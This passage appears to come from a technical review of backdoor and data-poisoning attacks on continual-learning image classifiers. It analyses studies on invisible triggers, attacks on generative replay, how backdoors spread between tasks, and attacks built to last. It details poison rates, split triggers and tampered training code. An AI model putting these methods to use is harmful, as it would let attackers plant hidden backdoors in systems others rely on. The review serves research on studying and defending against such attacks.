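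A program may easily detect a trigger that people cannot see. The corner pixels of a clean MNIST image are 0, so a one-line check for corners at 0.03 would find every tagged image. Colour photographs have no such easy test because their edges vary. Umer and Polikar chose the frame because it is simple and takes little computation, and they acknowledge that more elaborate invisible triggers already existed for stationary classifiers. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) lists several, including slight warps of the image, triggers generated by a second network, and triggers in the image's frequency spectrum.

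### Attacking three regularization methods

The attack on regularization methods works as it did in 2020. The attacker takes 1% of the current task's images, adds the frame and labels them "0". The 2021 and 2022 papers test EWC and two methods that use the same kind of penalty but measure a parameter's importance differently.

Online EWC replaces EWC's separate penalty for each earlier task with a single one, centred on the most recent parameter values. Its importance measure is a running sum,

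F̃(k) = γ · F̃(k−1) + F(k),

where F(k) is the Fisher information for task k and γ, at most 1, gradually discounts older tasks.

Synaptic intelligence (SI) measures importance during training rather than at the end of it. At each step it multiplies a parameter's movement by the negative of the loss gradient, which approximates how much that movement lowered the loss. If ω_i(k) is the total for parameter i over task k, and Δ_i(k) is the parameter's overall movement during the task, its importance is

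Ω_i = Σ_k ω_i(k) / (Δ_i(k)² + ξ),

where the small constant ξ prevents division by nearly zero.

This difference could affect how well each method protects a backdoor. EWC's measure shrinks for triggered images once the network classifies them very confidently. SI's measure counts the whole fall in the loss, so SI may protect a well-learned trigger better. These experiments cannot test this because they also poison the final task.

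Umer and Polikar attacked these three methods on rotated MNIST in the domain-incremental setting. Task 1 contains upright digits, and each of the other four tasks rotates them by a random angle of up to 60 degrees. This setup favours the attacker because all five tasks share the same ten outputs, and because the edges of the images, which EWC barely protects, stay mostly dark at every angle.

There is little evidence on SI from outside image classification. In *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS*, Salish and Kuniyilh (2026) attacked SI on computer network traffic, using a trigger generated by a second neural network. They needed to add the trigger to 20% of the normal-traffic data to lower the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, to about 0.7 on triggered attack traffic.

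### How generative replay works

Storing old examples takes space and may breach privacy rules. In *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017) proposed deep generative replay (DGR), which trains a second network, the generator, to produce imitations of those examples.

1. After each task, the learner keeps a copy of its classifier and its generator.
2. When a new task arrives, the old generator produces images that resemble those of all earlier tasks, and the old classifier labels them.
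3. The classifier trains on the new task's real images together with the generated ones.
4. The generator trains on the same mixture, so that it can later reproduce the new task as well as the old ones.

In the version that Umer and Polikar attacked, the classifier minimises

L = (1/T) · L_current + (1 − 1/T) · L_replay,

where T is the number of tasks so far. During the fifth task, replayed images therefore account for 80% of the loss. Their generator is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the image from that list. Feeding it random numbers produces new images.

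In plain DGR, the old classifier gives each generated image its single most likely label. DGR with distillation keeps the probabilities of all the classes instead, so a sloppy "1" might count as 90% "1" and 8% "7". The replay loss for one image is then

L_replay = −τ² · Σ_c ỹ_c · log p_c,

where ỹ_c and p_c are the old and new classifiers' probabilities for class c. The temperature τ, which van de Ven and Tolias set to 2, spreads both sets of probabilities more evenly across the classes. They found that distillation raised final accuracy on class-incremental permuted MNIST from 92.2% to 96.4%.

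How well this kind of replay works depends on the quality of its generator. Shin and colleagues trained a chain of five classifiers on MNIST. Only the first learned from real data, and each of the others learned from images and labels generated by its predecessor. Accuracy fell only from 98.81% to 98.56%. Performance did drop somewhat on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and the same weakness complicates the attack results on that dataset.

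### Replay as a defence, and the attacker's answer

Umer and Polikar argue that replay has a "built-in" defence against an attacker who does not know about it, because clean images of the target task keep returning to training with their correct labels. A simplified model shows how this could work. Let m(x) be the margin by which the network's evidence for an image's true class exceeds its evidence for the attacker's label, and let b be the amount that the frame adds to the attacker's label. A tagged image gets the false label when

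b > m(x).

If the attacker tags images from Task 5, as in the attack on EWC, training pushes b above m(x) for those images. Replay keeps m(x) high for Task 1 images, and nothing in training forces b to exceed m(x) for them. The backdoor may therefore work on Task 5 but fail on Task 1.

The attacker therefore adds the frame to images from Task 1, labels them "0" and slips them into the training data of a later task. Training now raises b above m(x) on the kind of image that the attacker wants the model to misread. Replay does little to prevent this, because the clean generated images have no frame. They strengthen the network's evidence for the right digit but never penalise it for answering "0" when a frame is present. They may even help the attacker, because the network trains on similar Task 1 digits with and without the frame, under different labels, and only the frame distinguishes them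 reliably.

The attack succeeds with only a small amount of poison. If replay divides its share of the loss equally among the earlier tasks, clean Task 1 images account for 20% of the loss during Task 5. The tagged images account for 1% of the current task's one-fifth share, or 0.2% of the total, so clean Task 1 images outweigh them by a hundred to one.

Neither paper reports how well replay withstands the simpler attack that uses the later tasks' own images. Replay plausibly helps defend against it, but how much is unknown, and the effect might be small on rotated MNIST because the same ten digits appear in every task.

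When the attacker poisons several tasks in a row, the tagged images also enter the generator's training data. The generator could then reproduce the frame in its replayed images, and the old classifier, which already has the backdoor, would give those images the attacker's label. Kang and colleagues later found that generators do reproduce a fixed white square, but a frame at 3% of full brightness is a much fainter pattern to copy. This cannot happen when the attacker poisons only the last task, because no replay follows it.

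### Results on Task 1

The table gives accuracy on Task 1 in per cent. In the attack columns, every test image carries the frame except those in class 0, the attacker's chosen class. Attack figures are averages over ten runs.

| Setting and benchmark | Method | No attack | Tasks 2–5 poisoned (2021) | Only Task 5 poisoned (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-incremental, rotated MNIST | EWC | 88.2 | 9.7 | 10 |
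| | Online EWC | 87.1 | 9.7 | 11 |
| | SI | 88.3 | 11.1 | 14 |
| | DGR | 95.5 | 11.6 | 11 |
| | DGR with distillation | 96.8 | 10.5 | 11 |
| Domain-incremental, split MNIST | DGR | 96.1 | 44.9 | 46 |
| | DGR with distillation | 98.6 | 45.4 | 45 |
| Domain-incremental, split SVHN | DGR | 63 | – | 14 |
| | DGR with distillation | 55 | – | 15 |
| Domain-incremental, split CIFAR-10 | DGR | 81 | – | 40 |
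| | DGR with distillation | 80 | – | 34 |
| Class-incremental, rotated MNIST | DGR | 72.9 | 8.9 | 8 |
| | DGR with distillation | 80.2 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Class-incremental, split MNIST | DGR | 84.1 | 42.0 | 43 |
| | DGR with distillation | 95.0 | 43.0 | 44 |

Accuracy on rotated MNIST stops falling at about 10% because the zeros are untagged. They make up 980 of the 10,000 test digits, so a perfect attack leaves accuracy at 9.8% at most. EWC's 9.7% in 2021 is consistent with a network that classified about 99% of the zeros correctly and every tagged digit incorrectly. SI did slightly better, at 14%, when the attacker poisoned only the last task, so it still classified at least one in about twenty tagged digits correctly.

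On split MNIST, the corresponding limit is 46.3%. A backdoor that works almost every time explains the 2022 paper's result of 45% better than random guessing, which is the paper's own comparison.

In the class-incremental version of rotated MNIST, the model has to identify the rotation as well as the digit, which makes 50 classes. Random guessing would score 2%, not the 10% that Umer and Polikar mention, so the scores of 8% to 10% again reflect the untagged zeros. The attack lowers the score less than in the domain-incremental setting only because the unattacked models scored lower here.

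In the domain-incremental setting, accuracy on the other tasks hardly changed on rotated and split MNIST. In other experiments, a few accuracies fell by four or five points. For example, accuracy on Task 3 of class-incremental rotated MNIST under DGR fell from 87% to 82%. The papers do not report run-to-run variation for the unattacked models, so it is hard to tell whether the poison caused these drops.

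Poisoning one task instead of four made very little difference, unlike in the 2020 experiments on permuted MNIST. Umer and Polikar describe attacking the first task at the end of the task sequence as the hardest case for the attacker. The target task is long past by then, but this is also the easiest case in one respect, because no clean training follows that could weaken the backdoor.

### The colour results

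The house-number results are the weakest evidence in the two papers. Umer and Polikar report attack success rates of 98% for DGR and 100% with distillation, measured as the share of tagged class 1 images that the network assigned to class 0. These rates don't show how often the unpoisoned network made the same mistake without any trigger.

The unpoisoned networks probably often misread ones as zeros even without the trigger. If Task 1 consists of the digits 0 and 1, its standard SVHN test set contains 1,744 zeros and 5,099 ones. A model that always answered "1" would score 74.5%, well above the unattacked learners' 63% (DGR) and 55% (DGR with distillation). The figures under attack imply that the poisoned networks recognised only about 49% and 59% of the untagged zeros, respectively. If the unpoisoned networks did equally well on zeros, they must already have misread about 32% and 46% of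 the ones. The frame raised those error rates to nearly 100%, which is still a large effect, but the networks had learned little about Task 1 for the attack to override.

The CIFAR-10 results are more convincing. Task 1 is to tell aeroplanes from cars, with 1,000 test images of each. Attack success rates of 99% and 100% mean that the poisoned networks classified nearly all tagged cars as aeroplanes. The same arithmetic suggests that these networks recognised 79% and 68% of the untagged aeroplanes, and that the unpoisoned networks misclassified fewer than one car in five. The frame therefore caused most of the errors. The lower overall score with distillation, 34% against 40%, comes almost entirely from mistakes on untagged aeroplanes, so it does not indicate a stronger backdoor.

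None of the tables reports a poisoned model's accuracy on a fully clean Task 1 test set. A network that had completely forgotten Task 1 and classified every image as "0" would therefore get the same score as one with a perfect backdoor. Such forgetting is unlikely on rotated MNIST, since the same network still classified about 96% of slightly rotated digits correctly. On the split benchmarks, accuracy on other tasks is much weaker evidence of accuracy on Task 1. The evidence that the backdoor leaves ordinary inputs unaffected is therefore stronger for those other tasks than for the one under attack.

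### What the attacker needs, and what an inspector would notice

To attack replay, the attacker needs images from the target task, which are easy to get for handwritten digits but harder to get for a hospital's scans. Umer and Polikar call it trivial to poison a task and then attack that same task. Because it uses these images, their attack on replay does much the same thing at a later date. It shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor for an old task during a new one, but not that a backdoor learned from one task's images spreads to another's. In these papers, the only evidence of such spread comes from the regularization methods on rotated MNIST, where the tasks are closely related.

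The requirement also makes the attack less stealthy. In the last task of split MNIST, the poison consists of about 120 handwritten 1s among 8s and 9s. In split CIFAR-10, it consists of about a hundred cars among ships and trucks. A person could notice these images without seeing the frame. In the class-incremental setting, a program could catch the poison from the labels alone, because "0" does not belong in a task about 8s and 9s. Umer and Polikar reply that the tagged images hide among the many clean images that replay generates, but those come from the learner's own generator, and a defender can inspect the incoming data before mixing the two.

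Even the attack on regularization methods uses false labels that a person could spot, since a rotated 7 labelled "0" looks wrong with or without a frame. The invisible trigger keeps an inspector from seeing what the mislabelled images have in common, which helps the attacker if the poisoned images pass for ordinary labelling errors.

Umer and Polikar left out methods that already failed without an attack. Van de Ven and Tolias had measured accuracies of 57.8% for EWC, 57.6% for online EWC and 63.8% for SI on domain-incremental split MNIST, where guessing gives about 50%. Generative replay also failed on class-incremental SVHN and CIFAR-10. Leaving these cases out is sensible if the aim is to destroy knowledge of an old task, but it means the two papers test regularization methods on a single benchmark. Poor tuning may also explain some of those failures. Van de Ven and Tolias later noted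 that an extremely large penalty would raise EWC to about SI's level, still well below generative replay with distillation.

Both papers cover only replay from a generator. Umer's dissertation extends the work to methods that store real examples and to CIFAR-100, and proposes a defence in which a visible pattern overpowers the hidden one. Stored examples can also carry a backdoor outside image classification. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin et al. (2026) poisoned the replay memory of a system that detects network attacks, using the timing between packets as the trigger. In most of their tests, nearly all triggered attack traffic passed as harmless, while accuracy on clean traffic stayed above 97%. Their attacker must tamper with the replay memory, which requires deeper access to the learner than supplying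 a few bad images.

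## Eleven methods tested: how a backdoor spreads between tasks

Umer and Polikar attacked generative replay with images from the task they were targeting, so their results don't show how far a backdoor spreads when the poison comes from a different task. Zhong and colleagues tested this in 2023 on eleven methods and in all three settings. They poisoned one task using its own images, trained the model on clean data for all the others, then added the trigger to test images from every task.

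### The methods and the attack

| Family | Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parameters | XdG | yes | – | – |
| Regularization | EWC | yes | yes | – |
| | Online EWC | yes | yes | – |
| | SI | yes | yes | – |
| | LwF | yes | yes | – |
| Replay | DGR | yes | yes | yes |
| | DGR with distillation | yes | yes | yes |
| | RtF | yes | yes | yes |
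| | ER | yes | yes | yes |
| | A-GEM | yes | yes | yes |
| | iCaRL | – | – | yes |

XdG (context-dependent gating) switches on a different random subset of the network's units for each task. RtF (replay through feedback) builds the generator into the classifier instead of training a second network. iCaRL stores selected real images of each class and classifies a new image by comparing it with the class averages. Zhong and colleagues left regularization methods out of the class-incremental tests because those methods perform poorly there even without an attack. They published task-incremental results for five representative methods.

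The attacker sees only the training data of the current task and has no access to the model, the training procedure or any other task. Poisoned images may make up at most 5% of the task's data. The attacker wants the model to misclassify triggered images from any task, without affecting clean images. This goal is broader than that of Umer and Polikar, who wanted one particular task to fail, but it is also easier to reach because any wrong answer counts.

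The main experiments used ten permuted MNIST tasks. Zhong and colleagues took a random 5% of the images from either the first or the last task, put a 6-by-6 checkerboard in the upper left corner of each, labelled them all as that task's first class and added them to its training data. They ran each experiment three times.

Because every poisoned image gets the same label, a 5% poison rate affects a large share of one class. The MNIST training set contains 5,923 zeros. After 3,000 stamped images labelled "0" are added, about a third of the images with that label are poisoned. The share is about 9% at a poison rate of 1%, and about 1% at a rate of 0.1%.

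The study measures accuracy on triggered images instead of attack success rate. Zhong and colleagues also ran the same triggered images through unpoisoned models, which shows how much the checkerboard alone lowers accuracy. But in the task-incremental setting, a fall in accuracy on other tasks shows only that the trigger disrupts them. It doesn't show whether the trigger steers predictions towards any one label.

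### Forward and backward spread

In the domain- and class-incremental settings, accuracy on triggered images of the poisoned task fell to nearly zero with every method. The backdoor also spread to other tasks, reaching later ones more easily than earlier ones. When Zhong and colleagues poisoned the first task of a DGR learner, accuracy on triggered images fell to nearly zero in all the later tasks. Poisoning the last task reduced it by only about 30% in the earlier ones.

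The weaker backward result also suggests that the protection Umer and Polikar attributed to replay is partial on permuted MNIST. After the attack on the last task, the DGR learner still correctly classified most triggered digits from earlier tasks.

A backdoor spreads forward only if it persists through later training and works on images that the network never saw with the trigger during the poisoned task. No training follows the last task, so a backdoor planted there can't be erased, but to spread backward it must override answers the network has already learned.

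Zhong and colleagues explain the asymmetry as a competition between the trigger and the ordinary evidence in the image. Networks readily learn shortcuts, so they fit a new trigger immediately and rely on it more than on the digit's shape. If the trigger is introduced in the first task, protection against forgetting keeps it dominant through later tasks. By the last task, the same protection has kept what the network learned from older images strong enough to compete with a new trigger.

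This account explains why the trigger has difficulty changing old answers. It is less clear why clean training on nine further tasks does not build up equally strong answers for those tasks. This is probably because clean training includes no images in which the digit must outweigh the trigger. In the notation used earlier for replay, training on each later task raises the margin m(x) only enough to classify clean images, and the trigger's contribution b may already be larger than that.

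Two features of DGR could also produce much of the asymmetry. One is that poison carries less weight in the loss when it arrives in a later task. Zhong and colleagues used van de Ven and Tolias's code and settings, which give the current task 1/T of the loss when T tasks have arrived. The 3,000 stamped images make up 4.8% of the first task's enlarged training set, and so 4.8% of its loss. In the tenth task, the same number of images accounts for about 0.5% of the loss.

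The other explanation is repetition. Poison in the first task can return through replay in each of the nine later tasks, whereas poison in the last task gets one round of training. EWC replays nothing and always gives the current task's loss full weight, so an asymmetry there would be clearer evidence for the competition account than the DGR result.

Zhong and colleagues argue that an attacker need not worry about weak backward spread when institutions such as hospitals take turns training a shared model in a repeating cycle, without sharing their data. Every earlier institution is then also a later one. They did not test a full cycle, in which the next round of clean training at each institution might also weaken the backdoor.

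### How replay carries the trigger

To test whether generative replay reproduces the trigger, Zhong and colleagues poisoned the first task of split MNIST, which contains only 0s and 1s, and looked at the images that the DGR generator produced during the third task. The checkerboard trigger appeared on the 0s and 1s, and also on the 2s and 3s, whose training data had been clean.

A generator can do this if it learns the corner pattern and the digit's shape as separate features, which it can then recombine. If the old classifier gives the attacker's label to a 2 with a checkerboard, the learner has produced a poisoned example that the attacker never made. The paper shows sample images of the effect but doesn't report how often it happens.

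The checkerboard trigger is easy to copy because it is bright and identical in every image. Kang and colleagues found that generative models do not capture triggers well when the pattern varies with the image.

Methods that store real examples can carry only the poison that reaches the store. Suppose a learner keeps 100 randomly chosen images per class. With the label shares calculated above, the store for class "0" would contain about 34 poisoned images at a poison rate of 5%, nine at 1% and one at 0.1%. At the lowest rate, the chance that it contains none is

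(1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 37%.

So in more than a third of such cases, the backdoor would have to survive without help from replay. iCaRL may store fewer poisoned images than random selection would, because it selects images that together approximate the class average, and stamped images of other digits may lie far from that average.

*Amnesia* describes an insider who controls only which stored examples are replayed during training and does not alter images or labels. By replaying some classes more and others less, the insider lowered final accuracy for four methods that store examples, including ER. The attack uses no trigger, but an attacker with the same access could replay stored poison more often.

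Attackers with less access can also harm these learners. In *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?*, Perla et al. (2025) assumed an attacker who cannot interact with the model and has no data in common with it. They prepared the poison on substitute models and found significant vulnerabilities across a range of class-incremental methods that store examples.

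### Why separate parameters helped

In the task-incremental setting, Zhong and colleagues found that a backdoor spread between tasks with every method they showed results for except XdG, even though separate outputs for each task should make this harder. They attribute XdG's resistance to the small overlap between the parts of the network that different tasks use.

Simple arithmetic shows how small the overlap can be. Suppose XdG switches on a random fifth of the units in each hidden layer for each task. Two tasks then have only a fifth of their active units in common. A connection between two hidden layers is active in both tasks only if they share the units at both ends, which happens for

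0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

of the connections that either task uses. Most of what the network learned about the trigger in one task is therefore switched off when it works on another.

The switching seems to matter more than which units a task relies on. Guo and colleagues trained an A-GEM learner on split CIFAR-10 and identified the units most important to each task. The largest overlap between two tasks was only 6.4%, although A-GEM makes no attempt to keep tasks separate. But all the other units in an A-GEM network also stay active and can still pass on a response to the trigger.

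XdG's protection also depends on what the attacker controls. Guo and colleagues designed a stronger attack in which the attacker runs the whole training process for one task and adds small amounts to the weights of the units that matter most. Across three benchmarks and two types of network, its attack success rates were 82% to 94% against XdG and 85% to 93% against A-GEM. XdG's resistance in the 2023 study is therefore evidence only of protection against attackers who can do no more than supply data.

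Separate parameters also do not stop a network from learning a backdoor in the poisoned task itself. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* tested a learner that adds a small module, called an expert, for each task and then freezes it. With 5% poison in every task of split CIFAR-100 and no defence, this learner had a clean accuracy of 89.9% and an attack success rate of 27.5%. DER++, which stores examples and shares its parameters between tasks, scored 42.9% and 35.8%, respectively. The separate experts prevented most of the forgetting but removed only a small part of the backdoor. Freezing also prevents later clean tasks from changing an expert that has already learned the trigger.

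### How little poison is enough

Zhong and colleagues repeated the domain- and class-incremental tests with poison rates of 5%, 2.5%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and 0.1%. For most methods, the attack worked consistently at rates above 1%, and accuracy on triggered inputs still fell clearly at 0.1%.

Their most striking figure comes from EWC in the domain-incremental setting. With 0.1% poison in the first task, average triggered accuracy over all ten tasks was 14.48%, about 80 points below the level without an attack. A rate of 0.1% means 60 stamped images among the 60,000 in that task, or one in 10,000 over the whole sequence. Even if triggered accuracy on the poisoned task was zero, the other nine tasks can have averaged no more than

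(10 × 14.48%) / 9 ≈ 16%.

The backdoor worked on most images, but how close this is to a perfect attack depends on whether the test included zeros, for which the attacker's label is correct. If it did, zeros alone could contribute almost ten percentage points of accuracy, and the network would have recognised only about one in twenty of the other digits. If the test left zeros out, the network recognised about one triggered digit in seven.

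This result complicates the earlier argument that EWC protects a backdoor only weakly. At this poison rate, a parameter that matters only for triggered images gets about a thousandth of the full protection, yet the backdoor survived nine clean tasks. Either it relied on parameters that clean images also need, or the later tasks did little to disturb it.

A network trained on the same tasks without protection against forgetting would help decide between these explanations. If the backdoor faded in that network but survived under EWC, the protection would be the cause of its survival. All eleven methods in the study include some protection, so the experiments show that a backdoor can survive in a continual learner, but not that continual learning preserves it.

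### Poisoning several tasks

A sequence of tasks gives the attacker repeated chances. Suppose the attacker succeeds in poisoning each of n tasks with probability p, independently of the others. All n tasks stay clean with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one contains poison is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 0.3 and n = 10, this is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.972,

which Zhong and colleagues give as 97.17%, compared with 30% for a model trained once. The attacker would poison np = 3 tasks on average, and the chance of poisoning at least three is about 62%.

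The weak point is independence. If one supplier provides the data for every task and the attacker either controls that supplier or does not, the chance stays at 30% however many tasks there are. Intermediate cases fall in between. Suppose half of all learners have suppliers that no attacker gets past, and the other half have careless ones that fail 60% of the time. The average risk per task is still 30%, but the chance of at least one poisoned task in ten is

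0.5 × (1 − 0.4^10) ≈ 50%.

The formula generally overestimates the risk when some learners are more vulnerable than others. Differences in risk between one learner's tasks make it a slight underestimate, provided that the attempts remain independent. A defender who catches one attempt may also tighten the checks on later data, which would lower the risk.

Many fixed datasets come from numerous suppliers, so the comparison with a stationary classifier also shouldn't count a fixed dataset as a single opportunity for poisoning. A dataset pooled from the same ten sources would contain poison just as often, but pooling would dilute it. One poisoned task also doesn't guarantee a backdoor in every task, since poison that arrives only in the last task spreads weakly to the earlier ones.

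Zhong and colleagues then put 1% poison into three of the ten tasks (2, 5 and 8) in domain-incremental permuted MNIST and trained four methods. Triggered accuracy fell as far as it had with 5% poison in a single task, and in some cases further. Each poisoned task contained 80% fewer stamped images, so an inspector checking one task at a time would have fewer to find. The total number of stamped images fell by only 40%, from 3,000 to 1,800.

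The attacker can also divide the trigger. In a second version of the attack, the stamped images in each poisoned task carried only a strip of the checkerboard, two rows high and six pixels wide. Zhong and colleagues then used the full checkerboard at test time. The attack worked about as well as before, although no training image had contained the whole pattern.

A likely reason is that the first layer's responses to separate strips add up when the strips appear together. The strips were also all linked to the same label, because the first class of every permuted MNIST task is the digit 0.

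### Weaker results on colour images

In their appendix, Zhong and colleagues repeated the tests on class-incremental split CIFAR-10 and split CIFAR-100. They tested the replay methods DGR, iCaRL, ER and brain-inspired replay on CIFAR-10, but only brain-inspired replay, a more elaborate form of generative replay, on CIFAR-100. The backdoor still spread between tasks and the attack over several tasks worked, but both effects were weaker than on MNIST.

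Their explanation is that these learners perform poorly on CIFAR and forget the backdoor along with everything else. They expect better learners to be clearly vulnerable. The labels may also have weakened the attack over several tasks. In the CIFAR-10 version, the strip in task 2 pointed to class 2 and the strip in task 5 to class 8, so the full trigger pulled the network towards two different classes.

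Later results give the prediction little support. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* compared learners that all used the same vision transformer, which was trained on a large photograph collection and then frozen. This earlier training helped several of them do well on CIFAR. The attacker stamped a 3-by-3 white square on 5% of the images in every task. The table shows results, in per cent, for five methods that store real examples.

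| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy without attack | CIFAR-10: attack success rate | CIFAR-100: accuracy without attack | CIFAR-100: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 95.9 | 13.1 | 43.0 | 45.1 |
| DER++ | 93.8 | 33.6 | 39.8 | 40.7 |
| ER-ACE | 95.5 | 52.1 | 59.0 | 0.8 |
| GEM | 95.9 | 47.2 | 75.9 | 2.5 |
| A-GEM | 86.5 | 14.2 | 46.9 | 44.9 |

Better memory, as measured by accuracy, did not consistently mean a stronger backdoor. On CIFAR-100, the backdoor almost completely failed on GEM and ER-ACE, the two most accurate learners. On CIFAR-10, DER and GEM were equally accurate, but the attack succeeded more than three times as often on GEM.

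These figures cannot refute the prediction either. Each comes from a single training run, and freezing most of the network may make a small square harder to learn. The high rates for the weaker CIFAR-100 learners may partly reflect ordinary forgetting. The attacker's label appears in every task, so a network that has forgotten the other old classes might predict that label more often even without the trigger. The study does not report how often unpoisoned networks gave that label to images with the trigger.

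Other evidence also suggests that backdoors do not automatically spread forward. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (2026) reports that representative existing attacks lose much of their success as class-incremental learners train on further tasks. In *BadGCL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same in networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. The success rates of eight existing attacks fell progressively over 35 tasks. Ten permuted MNIST tasks may be too short and too simple a sequence to show this decline.

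### Learners that see each example once

Several of the attacked methods, including GEM, A-GEM and ER-ACE, were designed to learn from a single pass over the data. But no published study appears to have focused a backdoor test on single-pass learning, and most attacks on these methods used repeated passes. Zhong and colleagues kept van de Ven and Tolias's training settings, which use each image many times, and Guo and colleagues trained for 100 passes. It is therefore hard to tell from the success of 60 stamped images against EWC whether they would work on a learner that sees each image once. *Amnesia* treats single-pass streams as a separate setting, and Kang and colleagues note that several earlier attacks on online learners required multiple passes.

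The main exception is the comparison in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, where the learners that store examples, including GEM, A-GEM and ER-ACE, made one pass over each task. A split CIFAR-10 task contains 10,000 images, so at a poison rate of 5% these learners trained on about 500 stamped images per task. Attack success rates ranged from 13% to 52%, which suggests that a single pass can plant at least a partial backdoor.

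But the conditions were easier than in a continuous data stream. The pre-trained network supplied useful features, the tasks had known boundaries, and a store of 500 examples let the network train again on some earlier images. If the store had the same poison rate as the training data, about 25 of its examples would have carried the trigger. The poison also arrived in all five tasks, so the experiment did not test whether a backdoor planted in one pass would survive even a single clean task.

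## Whether a backdoor survives later clean training

Umer and colleagues claimed that a continual learner retains false information, but they always poisoned the last task, so the claim went untested until 2023. That year, Zhong and colleagues poisoned the first of ten permuted MNIST tasks, and triggered images still fooled the networks after training on the nine clean tasks that followed. By contrast, Guo and colleagues later reported that ordinary backdoors weakened with each new task in their experiments, and they concluded that existing attacks are "ineffective" against continual learners.

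### How far the ordinary backdoors faded

Guo and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on the five two-class tasks of split CIFAR-10, using LwF to protect it against forgetting. They planted a backdoor in Task 1 and trained the other four tasks on clean data. They did this for three attacks: the fixed trigger of *BadNets*, a dynamic trigger that changes from image to image, and a clean-label attack with a barely visible trigger.

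The attack success rates averaged 75%, 74% and 73% over the five tasks. All three declined over the course of the tasks, as they did under DGR.

An average of 75% does not fit the word "ineffective" very well. If success started at 100%, the other four measurements must average

(5 × 75% − 100%) / 4 ≈ 69%.

A steady fall from 100% to 50% or a sudden collapse at the end would produce the same average. The averages therefore show only that the backdoor is becoming unreliable, and it would still work well for an attacker who needs it soon after planting it.

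Guo and colleagues also report no success rate for an unpoisoned network, so it is unclear what rate would show that the backdoor had vanished. In a two-class task, a network that ignores the trigger still gives the attacker's label to about half of the test images if the test includes the attacker's class. If the test excludes that class, such a network with 83% accuracy gives the attacker's label to about 17% of the images. Guo and colleagues do not say which test they used. If theirs included the attacker's class, a 75% success rate is only halfway between no backdoor and a perfect one.

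The paper also does not specify which task's images the later measurements use. Testing the backdoor on Task 1 images after training on Task 4 would measure persistence. Testing it on Task 4 images would measure forward spread, which also requires the trigger to work on unfamiliar images, so a backdoor could do badly on that test without having faded.

The other evidence for fading comes from heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the network's answer. Guo and colleagues put the trigger on a picture of a dog, which the poisoned network called a cat. At first the heat map centred on the trigger. As training under DGR went on, it moved to the dog's face and the network called the picture a dog again. This happened at Task 2 for the clean-label attack, Task 3 for *BadNets* and Task 4 for the dynamic trigger. These heat maps illustrate well how the trigger lost influence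 to the image's ordinary features, but they come from only one picture.

### Do moving parameters erase a backdoor?

Guo and colleagues explain the decline by the movement of the network's parameters. They measured this in a smaller network, with three fully connected layers, on split MNIST. For each layer i they added up the changes Δ in its neurons j from one task to the next and took the size of the total,

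L_i = ‖Σ_j Δ_i^j‖,

then combined these values into one figure per method. This is where the averages of 3.93 for EWC and 9.52 for A-GEM come from. Regularization methods moved less than replay methods overall, and the movement was unevenly distributed. It was largest in the third layer under EWC (5.63), in the first under LwF (7.19) and in the second under A-GEM (10.17).

These numbers say how far the parameters moved, but a backdoor's survival depends at least as much on the direction. A linear approximation in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* makes this easy to see. If training moves the parameters from θ to θ′, the network's output on a triggered image x changes by about

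∇f(x) · (θ′ − θ),

where ∇f(x) lists how sensitive that output is to each parameter. A large movement at right angles to ∇f(x) leaves the backdoor alone, and a small one straight along it can be fatal. The EWC and A-GEM figures describe only the length of θ′ − θ.

If less movement makes a backdoor last longer, as the explanation holds, regularization methods should preserve backdoors best. But the main demonstration of fading uses LwF, a regularization method, and Guo and colleagues did not run the three ordinary attacks under EWC, which had an average movement of only 3.93.

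For their second measurement, Guo and colleagues trained ResNet18 on split CIFAR-10 with A-GEM. They used the Fisher information to pick the 200 neurons that mattered most for Task 1, and picked another 200 at random. Over the later tasks, the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average and the random ones by 0.36. An appendix chart for what appears to be the same experiment gives 0.30 and 0.90, so the random neurons changed either about seven times or three times as much as the important ones. Guo and colleagues connect this with the small overlap they found between the neurons that different tasks rely on: later tasks mostly use other neurons, so training on them does little to change the ones that Task 1 needs.

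They then tested how this stability affects a backdoor. The network's error on the attacker's objective stayed low through all five tasks when they embedded the trigger in the important neurons, but rose sharply from Task 2 onwards when they embedded it in random neurons. This experiment, repeated with twenty random seeds, is the paper's best evidence that a backdoor's location affects how long it lasts. The result agrees with EWC's formula, which implies that a backdoor is safest in parameters that clean images also need. However, ordinary data poisoning doesn't control where the backdoor is stored. Training puts the response to the trigger wherever it most readily lowers the error, which may be only partly in stable neurons.

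### Two attacks designed to last

Guo and colleagues turned this finding into two attacks of their own. Both require more than the ability to supply bad data.

In the **latent task backdoor**, which succeeded against XdG, the attacker controls the training of one task and alters the weights most important to that task. A second term in the training objective keeps clean accuracy acceptable, and all other tasks train normally. In the **blind task backdoor**, the attacker never sees the data or the training run but has tampered with the code that calculates the loss. The code generates triggered examples and balances learning the current task, responding to the trigger, and limiting the rise in loss on earlier tasks.

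On split CIFAR-10 with LwF, the latent attack averaged 90% success and the blind attack 92%, about 15 points more than the three ordinary attacks. Of these two figures, only the latent attack's measures whether a backdoor survives clean training. The blind attack's tampered code runs during every task, so the network never trains on a clean task.

The backdoor survived later clean training in a range of tests. With EWC, success fell by less than two percentage points per task on split MNIST, whichever task the attacker controlled, and by less than 1.4 points on permuted MNIST. Using a trigger with random colours in a random position lowered success by 5 points under LwF and 2 under DGR. Guo and colleagues also photographed 200 scenes containing an orange ball, which served as a physical trigger, and success was still 86% under LwF and 82% under DGR. Two existing defences lowered the latent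 attack's success only slightly, from 90% to 89.5% and 88%.

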